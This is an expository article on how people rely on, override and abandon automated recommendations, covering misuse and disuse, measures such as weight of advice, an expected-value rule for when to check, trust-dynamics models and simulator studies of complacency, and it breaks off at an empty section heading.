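# How people rely on, override and abandon automated recommendations

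## What it means to rely on, override or abandon a recommendation

Many automated systems make recommendations, and a person decides what to do. For example, a physician orders a drug, and the hospital's prescribing software compares the dose with the patient's record and shows an alert that the dose is too high. The alert is a recommendation, which here means any output a person can accept, change or reject, including an alarm or a request to approve an action. The physician is the supervisor, the person with the authority to accept or reject the recommendation.

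The physician has to decide how closely to check the alert (read it, open the lab results, recalculate the dose, or none of these), whether to accept it and lower the dose, and, over months of such alerts, whether to keep using the system at all. None of these three decisions determines the others. A physician can check thoroughly and rightly reject the alert. The systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* lists reasons for this that hospital reviewers accept, including that the patient has already tolerated the dose and that the physician will monitor the patient. A physician can also lower the dose without reading past the alert's first line. And a physician who gave up on the alerts long ago may still dismiss each one, because the order will not go through otherwise.

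Relying on a recommendation means acting on it. Overriding it means rejecting or changing that one recommendation while continuing to use the system. Abandonment means ceasing to use the system, whether by ignoring it, switching it off or withdrawing it. By these definitions, a physician who dismisses alerts without reading them has abandoned the system, though the hospital's log will show only overrides. Even a single override can be hard to identify in a log. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a study of medication alerts, counts an override when the physician leaves the order unchanged or enters an identical one within 48 hours. The researchers added the second criterion after noticing that many physicians complied with an alert and then entered the same prescription again.

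### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The usual terms for what goes wrong come from Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote in 1997 about machinery such as automatic landing systems. "Use" is their neutral term for an operator's choice to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which means accepting wrong recommendations or checking less than the risk of error warrants. Disuse is underreliance, which means rejecting or ignoring correct recommendations. Designers and managers, rather than operators, commit abuse when they automate a task without due regard for its effect on the people who must work with the result.

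Abuse can easily look like the supervisor's fault. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, and the false alarms to designers who did not consider how rare the danger is. Suppose 10 orders in 10,000 are dangerous, and the software catches all 10 but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. About 200 of its 210 alerts are then false. A physician who stops reading them is disusing the system and will eventually miss a dangerous order, but whoever set the threshold deserves much of the blame.

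Some narrower terms describe kinds of misuse and disuse. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less often than its risk of failure warrants, and so missing failures. Researchers have produced it in simulators since the 1990s. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on recommendations instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It can lead to a commission error, such as cutting a correct dose because an alert advised it, or an omission error, such as letting a dangerous dose through because no alert appeared. Counts of overrides exclude such omission errors because there was no alert to override. Approval fatigue is a decline in attention to requests for approval as their number grows. Algorithm aversion, a form of disuse, is preferring human judgement to an algorithm that one knows, or can see, performs better. Experimenters have found it in people who had just watched the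 algorithm err.

All of these terms describe what people do or tend to do, whereas trust is an attitude. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more, apparently because turning to a machine involved fewer social barriers.

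### The four cases

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the supervisor can accept or reject it. Appropriate reliance means accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 900 of them right. One supervisor accepts them all. Another overrides 100 recommendations at random, on average 90 right ones and 10 wrong ones. A third, more discerning supervisor also overrides 100 recommendations, 90 of them wrong and 10 right.

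| | Right, accepted | Right, overridden | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, overridden | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the case is | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance | |
| Accepts everything | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides 100 at random | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 820 |
| Overrides 90 wrong, 10 right | 890 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 980 |

Two of these supervisors have the same override rate, 10%, and one of them makes 160 more right decisions than the other. In fact a 10% override rate on this system is compatible with anything from 800 right decisions (every override hits a right recommendation) to 1,000 (every override hits a wrong one). The arithmetic is simple: right decisions equal the number of right recommendations, minus the right ones overridden, plus the wrong ones overridden. So overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides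 land on wrong recommendations, which is a demanding condition when nine recommendations in ten are right. (All this holds for yes-or-no answers. A physician who rejects a wrong dose can still pick another wrong dose.)

Actual supervisors can fall well short of the discerning one. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, and gave them advice that the language model GPT-5.1 had generated beforehand. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials: 20.8 percentage points were overrides of correct advice and 9.7 were overrides of wrong advice. They ended up right about 64% of the time, when accepting everything would have given them 75%. They were not overriding blindly, since random overrides at the same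 rate would have left them at about 60%. They rejected roughly 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they had some sense of which was which, but not nearly enough to pay for the overrides. (None of them were car dealers, and they earned a flat fee however well they did.)

Final accuracy can also mislead. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) points out that a change to a system can raise accuracy merely by getting people to accept more of its recommendations. In the used-car experiment, accuracy was 61.8% among participants who saw only the overall advice and 66.9% among those who also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation. Yet the better-informed group was no better at catching wrong advice. They caught 35% of it, compared with 44% in the other group, a difference that may be due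 to chance. Their accuracy was higher because they agreed with the advice more often, and it was right three times in four. With a much worse system, agreeing more often would lower accuracy.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance. A supervisor with good grounds to think a recommendation 95% likely to be right should normally accept it, and will now and then accept a wrong one. The four-case table counts that as overreliance, though the supervisor made no error of judgement. They propose instead to measure how often people follow the AI when it differs from their own answer, and to compare people's results with those of an ideal reasoner who has the same information. They divide the shortfall into a loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and a loss from following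 it in the wrong cases. In the worked example, the two supervisors who override anything each override 100 recommendations, which is also the number of wrong ones. If the available information would let an ideal supervisor spot every error, both have the right overall level of reliance, and the whole gap of 160 comes from how well they tell good recommendations from bad.

Guo and colleagues also measure losses in payoffs rather than errors. This seems right for the physician, because missing an overdose and reducing a dose needlessly are not equally serious mistakes.

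### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the recommendation. It can overstate reliance, because a supervisor who never looks at the advice but would have given the same answer anyway scores as highly reliant. To avoid this, researchers can ask people for their own answer first and then measure the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. The two measures can differ widely. In one comparison from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with panels of AI advisers, participants facing a unanimous panel ended up agreeing with it 91% of the time but switched to its answer in only 56% of initial disagreements.

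For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 110 has moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that this is the only common measure that extends to numerical estimates like these. However, it is unreliable when the advice is close to the first guess. With a first guess of 100, advice of 101 and a final answer of 103, the weight is 3, which has little meaning. If the advice equals the first guess, the formula divides by zero.

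Researchers therefore clean the data, which involves choices. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, dropped cases with a gap below five units and limited the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1. This gave a weight of 0.41 on advice from a personal AI, while fitting a weight to the pooled forecasts gave 0.55.

Averages can also hide differences in how people use advice. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (2026), analysed over 100,000 judgements from 49 studies and found that people often keep their own figure or adopt the adviser's outright instead of averaging the two. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies more people declined the advice than compromised. A mean weight of 0.5 could therefore describe a group whose members all move halfway towards the system's figure, or one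 in which half adopt it and half ignore it, and these groups would need quite different remedies.

Researchers use questionnaires to measure trust. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to assess people's use of AI, describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form, both validated for current AI applications in 2025. Scores on both vary with how trustworthy the system is, and scores on the short form predict whether people intend to rely on it, which is different from whether they actually do. Some researchers ask only about the intention. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a dashboard with a chatbot for industrial tasks, "intended reliance" means what participants said they would be willing to do.

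Whether supervisors rely on a recommendation depends partly on when they see it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked at photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. When students saw a computer aid's verdict before answering, they erred with probability 0.27 if the aid was wrong and 0.13 if it was right, so misuse outweighed disuse. In related experiments, students saw the verdict only after answering, and at the end chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to timing. But students in the first case were deciding whether to accept a verdict, while those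 in the second were deciding whether to hand the job over, and the same person need not decide both alike.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and the measures they used. Their main criticism is that agreement and switching rates don't account for whether the advice was right. Better measures track how often people correct a wrong first answer when the advice is right, and how often they keep a right first answer when the advice is wrong. Ten of the experiments used the former measure and nine the latter. Both require a first answer from the person, which 20 of the experiments asked for but many real jobs never do.

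The review also finds gaps that no formula can fix. Twenty of the experiments recruited crowd workers or other novices, and seven only simulated the AI. Most treated reliance as a series of one-off choices, so they provide little evidence of how it develops as people get used to a system, and they hardly cover abandonment. Nearly all the measures also require a known right answer from a fixed list, but a generative model's output may be partly right, or right for one user and not for another.

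### What each kind of study can show

In simulators and laboratory experiments, researchers usually decide which recommendations are wrong, so they can observe all four cases. They can also vary one thing at a time, such as the stakes or the outcome feedback (learning after a decision whether the recommendation, one's own judgement, or both were right), and so show what causes a change in behaviour. But the participants are often novices in a short session with little to lose. Records from hospitals, courts and businesses cover professionals doing real work over months or years. They are the best source on how often people override recommendations, but often nobody has established who was right. Studies of people approving the actions of AI agents come closest to current systems, but those that count approvals without judging the actions can't show whether the approvals were right.

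Accident reports reconstruct a single failure in detail, often including the design and management decisions behind it. They cannot show how often such failures happen, because investigators do not write reports on uneventful days. Trials of new interfaces, training or procedures can show whether a remedy works, at least for the people and the system in the trial. To judge whether a supervisor checks too much or too little, researchers need a standard, which they derive from mathematical models of how often the supervisor should check.

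## Models of when to check and how trust changes

A supervisor who checks every recommendation redoes much of the system's work, but without any checks every error gets through. A simple expected-value calculation gives a rule for how much to check, based on how much harm errors do, how common they are and how good the checks are.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a recommendation is wrong with probability p, and accepting a wrong one costs L. A supervisor who accepts it unchecked expects to lose pL. Checking costs c in time and effort, and catches an error with probability d. A supervisor who checks therefore pays c and still loses L whenever the check misses an error, for an expected total of c + p(1 − d)L. This is less than pL when

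p × L × d > c

A check is worth making when the expected loss it prevents outweighs the time, effort and money it takes. That expected loss is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, times the chance that the check would catch the error, times the loss the error would cause.

If an uncaught error loses 1,000, a check catches half of all errors and each check costs 1, then checking is worthwhile when more than 1 in 500 recommendations is wrong. When 1 in 100 is wrong, a check saves 5 on average, which is more than it costs. When 1 in 1,000 is wrong, a check saves only 0.5, so the supervisor should skip it.

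So a supervisor who stops checking a very reliable system may be right to stop, even though some errors will get through. Over 100,000 recommendations with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the 100 wrong ones cost 100,000. Checking everything would save half of that and cost 100,000 in effort. Anyone who later examined one of those errors would find that nobody had checked, which looks like complacency. Lee and See cite the engineering psychologist Neville Moray for the view that operators who miss failures may be monitoring in a "eutactic" way, his term for balancing the cost of looking against the probability of failure. (The other explanation they give is that excessive trust and lax monitoring reinforce each other.)

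*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* notes that some researchers call reliance excessive when people accept recommendations more often than the system is right. Under that definition, a supervisor who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right 999 times in 1,000 would be relying on it excessively.

Higher stakes make checking worthwhile at lower error rates. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even error rate falls to 1 in 5,000, so a system that errs once in 1,000 cases is now worth checking every time. The catch rate matters just as much. A supervisor who has almost no chance of recognising an error gains almost nothing by checking, so a required sign-off can be useless even when the potential loss is large.

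The simple form of the rule leaves out the harm that checking can do. People who check also reject correct recommendations, as the participants judging used-car prices often did. If checking leads the supervisor to reject 1% of correct recommendations, losing 100 each time, every check adds an expected loss of about 1, and the break-even error rate doubles to about 1 in 250.

Supervisors can also do better by using separate error rates for different kinds of cases. Suppose a system errs once in 1,000 cases overall, but 90% of its errors occur in the 10% of cases that are unusual. Checking an unusual case saves 4.5 on average, while checking an ordinary one saves about 0.06, so the supervisor should check only the unusual cases.

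### Alarms and silence

An alarm system makes a recommendation even when it is silent, because silence amounts to advice that nothing needs doing. Suppose the dangerous event occurs in 1 of 1,000 cases, and the system detects 99% of events but also sounds in 5% of uneventful cases. In 100,000 cases this gives:

| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 99 | 1 |
| No event | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, about 2%, are true. The lack of an alarm is wrong about once in 95,000 cases. Better detection would hardly help, since it could add at most one true alarm. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

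Checking every alarm can be worthwhile even when 98% of them are false. Suppose ignoring a real event costs 1,000, and checking an alarm costs 1 and catches half of the real events. Checking then saves an average of 9.7 per alarm, before subtracting the cost of the check. If a check costs 10, ignoring every alarm is slightly better. A high rate of dismissed alerts, such as hospitals record, is therefore not enough to show that the staff are wrong. At either cost, checking while the system is silent is not worthwhile, because it saves only about 0.005 on average.

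In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguishes "compliance", which is acting on an alarm, from "reliance", which is holding off while there is no alarm. This is a narrower meaning of "reliance" than the usual one. For a rational supervisor, false alarms are mainly a reason to comply less, and misses are mainly a reason to rely less.

People don't seem to keep their trust in a system's alarms entirely separate from their trust in its silence. In several laboratory tasks, false alarms made participants less willing to respond to alarms and less willing to trust silence, while misses mostly reduced their trust in silence. The effect of false alarms on trust in silence is hard to justify, because a system set to sound at the slightest sign usually misses less, so its silence deserves more trust. One proposed explanation is that false alarms are more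 noticeable than misses.

People can also respond too much to warnings. In an earlier experiment by Meyer, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator whose validity varied. They adjusted partly to the warnings' validity but kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment. Worthless warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display the students were judging.

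### Trust weighed against self-confidence

Few supervisors know the probabilities and costs required to apply the checking rule. Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman used similar expected-value reasoning in 2000 to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures, but this analysis does not describe how operators actually choose. John Lee and Neville Moray had studied operators' choices in experiments published in 1992 and 1994. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant in which faults occurred, and they could leave controls such as the pumps on automatic or work them by hand.

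Lee and Moray concluded that operators weigh their trust in the automation against their confidence in their own manual control. They tend to use the automation when trust is higher and to take over when self-confidence is higher. A fault lowered trust most when it occurred, but because trust had inertia, part of the effect came later and faded gradually. According to Lee and See, an equation of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how operators used the automation. A fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

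Self-confidence can be mistaken. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which the automation was modelled on the participants' own performance and did exactly as well, yet they had more confidence in themselves than in it. Lee and See also cite a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city, where self-confidence was high, than in an unfamiliar one.

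Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned this account into a set of equations. Their operator forms a belief about how capable the automation is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and trust moves towards that belief:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × believed capability

Here s sets how quickly trust responds to new information. Self-confidence follows the same equation, with a belief about manual control in place of the belief about the automation. The operator's preference is trust minus self-confidence. An operator who is using the automation takes manual control only when the preference falls below a negative threshold, and returns control to the automation only when it rises above the matching positive threshold.

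For example, take s = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.27, as Gao and Lee did, and leave out the random noise in their model. Trust starts at 0.9 and self-confidence stays at 0.6. A fault then reduces the automation's capability to 0, and the operator sees this immediately. After one period trust is 0.45, which is below self-confidence by less than the threshold, so the operator keeps using the automation. After two periods trust is about 0.23 and the operator takes over. The fault is then repaired and capability returns to 0.9. Over the next five periods trust climbs to 0.56, 0.73, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.88. The operator switches back only after the fifth, so returning to the automation takes three periods longer than abandoning it did.

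This recovery assumes that the operator can watch the automation perform while not using it, as an air traffic controller can see what the radar shows without acting on it. A photocopier's sorter, by contrast, has to be used before anyone can see how well it sorts pages. When the operator can't observe unused automation, the model has the operator's belief drift back towards its starting value. If the belief closes one-fiftieth of the gap each period, a rate that Gao and Lee tried, the operator in the example takes about 170 periods to return instead of five. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference explains why trust in Lee and Moray's pump never fully recovered after it became more reliable, while participants in some other studies went back to repaired automation without delay.

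Gao and Lee compared the model with the behaviour of 24 people who ran a pasteurisation plant over 38 four-minute trials. The model explained 74% to 79% of the variance in their use of automatic control. Participants tended to spend a whole trial in one mode or the other, and the model reproduces this only with its threshold. In one condition, setting the threshold to zero cut the variance explained from 79% to 6%. However, Gao and Lee chose some of the parameter values by searching for a good fit to these same data, so their result shows that the model can describe these operators, which is easier than predicting what new ones will do.

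### What trust should track

Lee and See (2004) add a standard for judging trust, which they call calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse, and too little to disuse.

A supervisor's trust can be well calibrated on average but too low for some recommendations and too high for others. Suppose a prescribing system issues equal numbers of dose warnings and interaction warnings, and 95% of the dose warnings are right but only 55% of the interaction warnings are. A physician who treats every warning as 75% likely to be right has the correct average. Lee and See would call this trust low in resolution, because it stays the same despite a large difference in capability. It is also low in functional specificity, because it attaches to the system as a whole rather than to each of its functions. Trust can also lack temporal specificity, for example if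 a software update makes the interaction warnings much less accurate in March and the physician's trust doesn't fall until June.

In Lee and See's account, people base trust on how well the automation has performed, how it works and what its designers built it for. This helps explain why, in process-control experiments they review, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error. An operator who understands a constant error can compensate for it, and people do keep using automation that they know has a fault. The checking rule also supports continued use, since a known fault calls for checks only where it applies.

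Lee and See also describe a feedback loop between trust and use. If two operators of identical machines start with slightly different levels of trust, one may switch the automation on, see it work and trust it more, while the other never switches it on and so never sees how it performs. A small initial difference in trust can therefore become a large one. The loop can also sustain too much trust, because people who trust automation highly monitor it less and so may not notice its occasional faults.

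### Updating trust after each success or failure

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) gives an example of trust in a pump over 60 trials. Trust rose mildly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after trials 26 and 40. Any model of trust over time needs to allow for this asymmetry.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, do so with two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Predicted trust is

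trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. (Formally, trust follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion, and the formula is its mean.) Suppose a person starts with α = 6 and β = 2, and a success counts 1 but a failure counts 3:

| Outcome | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
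| Success | 7 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Success | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Failure | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| Success | 9 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Success | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |

Trust returns to 0.80 after twelve successes in all. If the same failure came after 50 successes instead of two, trust would fall only from 0.97 to 0.92.

After many cases the starting values stop mattering. If the system succeeds with probability r, trust settles at

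r × success weight / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

For a system that is right 90% of the time, the weights in the example give a long-run trust of 0.75. With equal weights it would be 0.90.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while an automated detector flagged threats in the drones' images. The detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most participants, failures affected trust more than successes did. The model's typical error in predicting trust was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's time-series model. Its predictions relied partly on each person's actual trust ratings, which it received every ten trials after an initial ten. With a rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085.

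The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted participants into those whose trust changed as the model predicted, "oscillators" whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers" who hardly trusted the detector whatever it did. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), which fitted the same kind of model to each participant separately, also found three types.

### What happens after one failure

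Under the checking rule, the right response to a failure depends on what the supervisor already knew. With the earlier costs, checking breaks even at an error rate of 1 in 500. A supervisor who has seen 10 errors in 10,000 recommendations and now sees another should still not check, because the estimated error rate is only about 1 in 900. A supervisor who sees the first error at the 101st recommendation has a record of about 1 in 100 and should start checking. But if a failure suggests that something has broken, the old record may no longer apply.

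Guo and Yang's model has a similar property, since early failures move trust more than late ones. This fits evidence from automated driving in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), where the first stretch of unreliable driving reduced participants' trust much more than later ones did, and trust then typically recovered by less than it had initially grown. But a fall in trust may not change behaviour immediately. In Gao and Lee's model, one failure may have no visible effect on what the operator does, and the next may make them switch to full manual control.

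Newer evidence suggests that stated beliefs may also move in jumps. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people received AI advice on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported how likely it was to be right in future. The reanalysis compared these reports with a formula like Guo and Yang's, but with equal weights for success and failure. Under this formula, someone who starts with a belief of 80%, held as firmly as if based on ten past cases, should drop to 73% after one failure.

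On average, people's reports moved about half as far as the benchmark, but 67.3% of reports did not change at all, and those that did moved about 95% as far as the benchmark. Reports were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person had expected. People may have rounded away small shifts in some of the unchanged reports, and the 95% figure excludes unchanged reports, so it does not show that people learn almost perfectly. Still, a model in which trust shifts a little after every outcome may describe the average well but not most individual trials.

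### Where behaviour departs from the rule

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish several ways operators go wrong. They may not realise they can choose between automatic and manual control, they may misjudge how good each option is, or they may knowingly pick the worse one. The participants who had more confidence in themselves than in equally good automation misjudged how good each option was. The students who had learned that an aid was far more accurate than they were, but still chose their own answers, seem closer to knowingly picking the worse option.

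It is harder to tell whether giving extra weight to failures is a mistake or ordinary prudence. Failures often do more harm than successes do good, but the checking rule already includes that harm in L. A supervisor who also counts each failure three times when estimating how often the system errs is counting the harm twice, and will check too much or abandon the system too soon. This criticism applies only if people use trust as an estimate of reliability, and trust ratings may partly express how much a failure would matter.

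The models differ on how higher stakes affect when people intervene. Guo and Yang's formula has no term for the size of the loss. Gao and Lee's model accounts for stakes only through the threshold, which they expect to be higher for important or risky decisions because people deliberate longer over them. With a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.27, the operator in the earlier example would stay with the failed automation for three periods instead of two. Under the checking rule, however, higher stakes should make a supervisor intervene at a lower error rate. The equations therefore imply that careful deliberation could delay a takeover when delay would do the most harm, but the pasteurisation experiment did not test this.

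Both trust models also depend on the supervisor finding out how well the automation did. In many jobs, errors surface late or never, and an unnoticed error looks like a success. Suppose the system in the earlier example fails 10% of the time but the supervisor notices only a fifth of its failures. With the same weights, Guo and Yang's formula then gives a long-run trust of 0.94 instead of 0.75.

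## Simulator experiments on monitoring automation

In a simulator, researchers can plant automation failures and count how many the participant misses. They usually keep the participant busy with other tasks. Many of the experiments use NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a desktop computer program that imitates cockpit work. The participant uses a joystick to hold a drifting cursor on its target, and switches pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level. Meanwhile, an automated aid monitors the engine gauges and corrects any that go out of range. Occasionally the aid fails to correct one, and the participant has to notice and press a key. Missing such a failure is called an omission error.

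### Monitoring alongside other work

The best-known results come from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people took part in two experiments, with up to four 30-minute sessions each. Some worked with an automated aid that caught 88% of malfunctions throughout, and others with one that caught about half. For the rest, the aid alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

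Participants whose aid had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose aid varied in reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly every failure, however reliable the aid was. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were busy tracking the cursor and managing the fuel.

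A gap this large can cancel the benefit of a better aid. Out of 100 malfunctions, the 88% aid misses 12. If the 33% figure holds for people using that aid, the participant catches 4 of those, for a total of 92. The varying aid catches only about 70 on average, but the participant using it is more watchful and catches about 25 of the remaining 30, for a total of 95.

Four years earlier, a similar experiment had found almost no difference between people monitoring with and without an automated aid. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. Half of the students had an aid that announced when two aircraft were at the same altitude on the same flight path. The aid missed two of the 24 times this happened, one early in the session and one near the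 end. The aided students caught these two events 35 times out of a possible 40 and the unaided students caught them 36 times out of 40, although Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aided students to miss more.

Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students had worked hard because the instructions told them that backing up the aid was an important part of the job. The aided students did rate their effort and attentiveness as high as the unaided students did. But the 1993 results point to a simpler explanation, which is that the students had no other job competing for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the later research and concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one. (With 20 people in each group, the 1989 experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage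 points, but hardly one of 49.)

### The first failure

The aid's one visible effect on the students was to slow them in noticing the first conflict it missed. Those with the aid took 28 seconds on average, compared with 14 seconds for those without it. For the conflict near the end, the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance.

Researchers call this pattern the first-failure effect, in which people handle the first failure after a run of good performance worse than later ones. The effect was mild here, since every student caught the first conflict that the aid missed. The gap between the aided and unaided students also closed mainly because the unaided students slowed down over two hours, while the aided students hardly got faster. Without an unaided group for comparison, researchers could easily mistake fatigue for complacency, or miss complacency because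 fatigue hid it.

Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman (1996) reduced the number of failures to one per 30-minute session, which is closer to how rarely real automation fails. Most participants caught the failure when monitoring was their only task, but only about half did when they also had to do a tracking task and manage fuel. More participants missed the failure when it occurred in the last ten minutes of the session than when it occurred in the first ten.

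Dick de Waard and colleagues (1999) found much the same in a driving simulator. Twenty people rode in a car on an automated highway, where the system controlled speed and distance. When it failed to keep a safe distance from another car, the drivers had to take over, and only half did. Testing each driver on one failure is realistic but gives little data. With 20 drivers, the true share who would take over could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

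Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested whether experience with a system makes this worse. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand over three sessions while monitoring several displays. The researchers also tested whether participants could catch a single automation failure. People monitored less well when the system was more reliable, particularly on displays that took some thought to read. Trust rose with reliability, and people who trusted the system more monitored it less well.

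People usually watch automation more closely after they notice it fail, then less closely as their trust recovers. The 1993 experiment gives a rough idea of how long this takes. Participants did not start missing failures after ten minutes of good performance between bad spells, but they did after about 20 minutes of unchanging performance. The volunteers dealt with frequent malfunctions, so the figure may not apply to a pilot who sees one failure in a career.

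How much an aid's first failure harms performance also depends on the type of failure. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had participants diagnose faults in a simulated process plant with an aid that was right several times in a row, then gave either no advice or wrong advice. Participants were slower and somewhat less accurate when the aid gave no advice, but their accuracy fell much further when its advice was wrong.

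### How reliable an aid must be to help

If people catch only some of an aid's failures, an unreliable enough aid should leave them worse off than no aid. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated in 2007 that this happens when the aid is less than about 70% reliable, a figure designers often cite.

According to Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) in *Separation Management*, Wickens and Dixon derived their 70% figure from 35 comparisons in 16 studies where people did a task with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened performance and 0 if there was no significant difference, with a few scores of 2 or −2 for studies that tested several levels of reliability. They fitted a straight line to the scores, and it crossed zero at 70% reliability. Rein and colleagues give the 95% confidence interval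 as 63% to 77%. Parasuraman and Manzey give a margin of 14% either way, which is twice as wide.

Rein and colleagues needed a threshold of this kind for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was considering whether to show the warnings from its conflict-prediction software on the radar controller's own display. They repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their fitted line was

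effect of the aid = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

where the effect is the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. It reaches zero at a reliability of 0.65, close to the earlier estimate. However, the 95% interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72, and reliability explained only 24% of the variation in effects.

The evidence for any threshold comes from very few experiments. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and the same research group ran both, with similar flying tasks. Without those two studies, the line has no crossing point. The individual results also don't fit a single cutoff. In one visual search task, a 67% reliable aid helped a great deal, while in a drone simulation, people with an 80% reliable aid did slightly worse than people with none.

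These exceptions fit the 1993 finding about competing tasks. All nine comparisons in which the aid did harm came from experiments where people had several tasks and the aided one was secondary. The aid helped in every experiment where the aided task was the only one. A busy supervisor may therefore need a considerably better aid than a supervisor who can give the aided task full attention.

The threshold also depends on what counts as a correct response. In these analyses, reliability is the share of all cases the aid gets right, including those in which it correctly gives no alert. An aid that monitors for rare events can therefore score very well while missing most of them. One aid in the FAA's collection was 95% reliable but caught only 40% of its targets. The FAA's own software was above the 65% mark if every correct non-alert was counted and below it if none were.

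Two aids with the same reliability can also cause different problems. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, compared two aids for drone pilots that were both right 60% of the time. One aid's errors were mostly missed faults, and pilots looked away from the ground surveillance task to check the instruments themselves. The other's were mostly false alarms, and pilots were slow to look at the instruments when an alarm sounded. A designer therefore can't predict from the reliability figure alone whether surveillance or the response to real faults will suffer.

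Bad aids did harm even though participants in these studies could see all the raw information and knew the aid was imperfect. They could have ignored it and done as well as people without one. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put the threshold for harm at around 75% reliability and note that people may keep depending on an aid below it, even when they would do better without its advice. This is overreliance, although a frequently wrong aid may also do some harm by interrupting.

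### Parasuraman and Manzey's attention account

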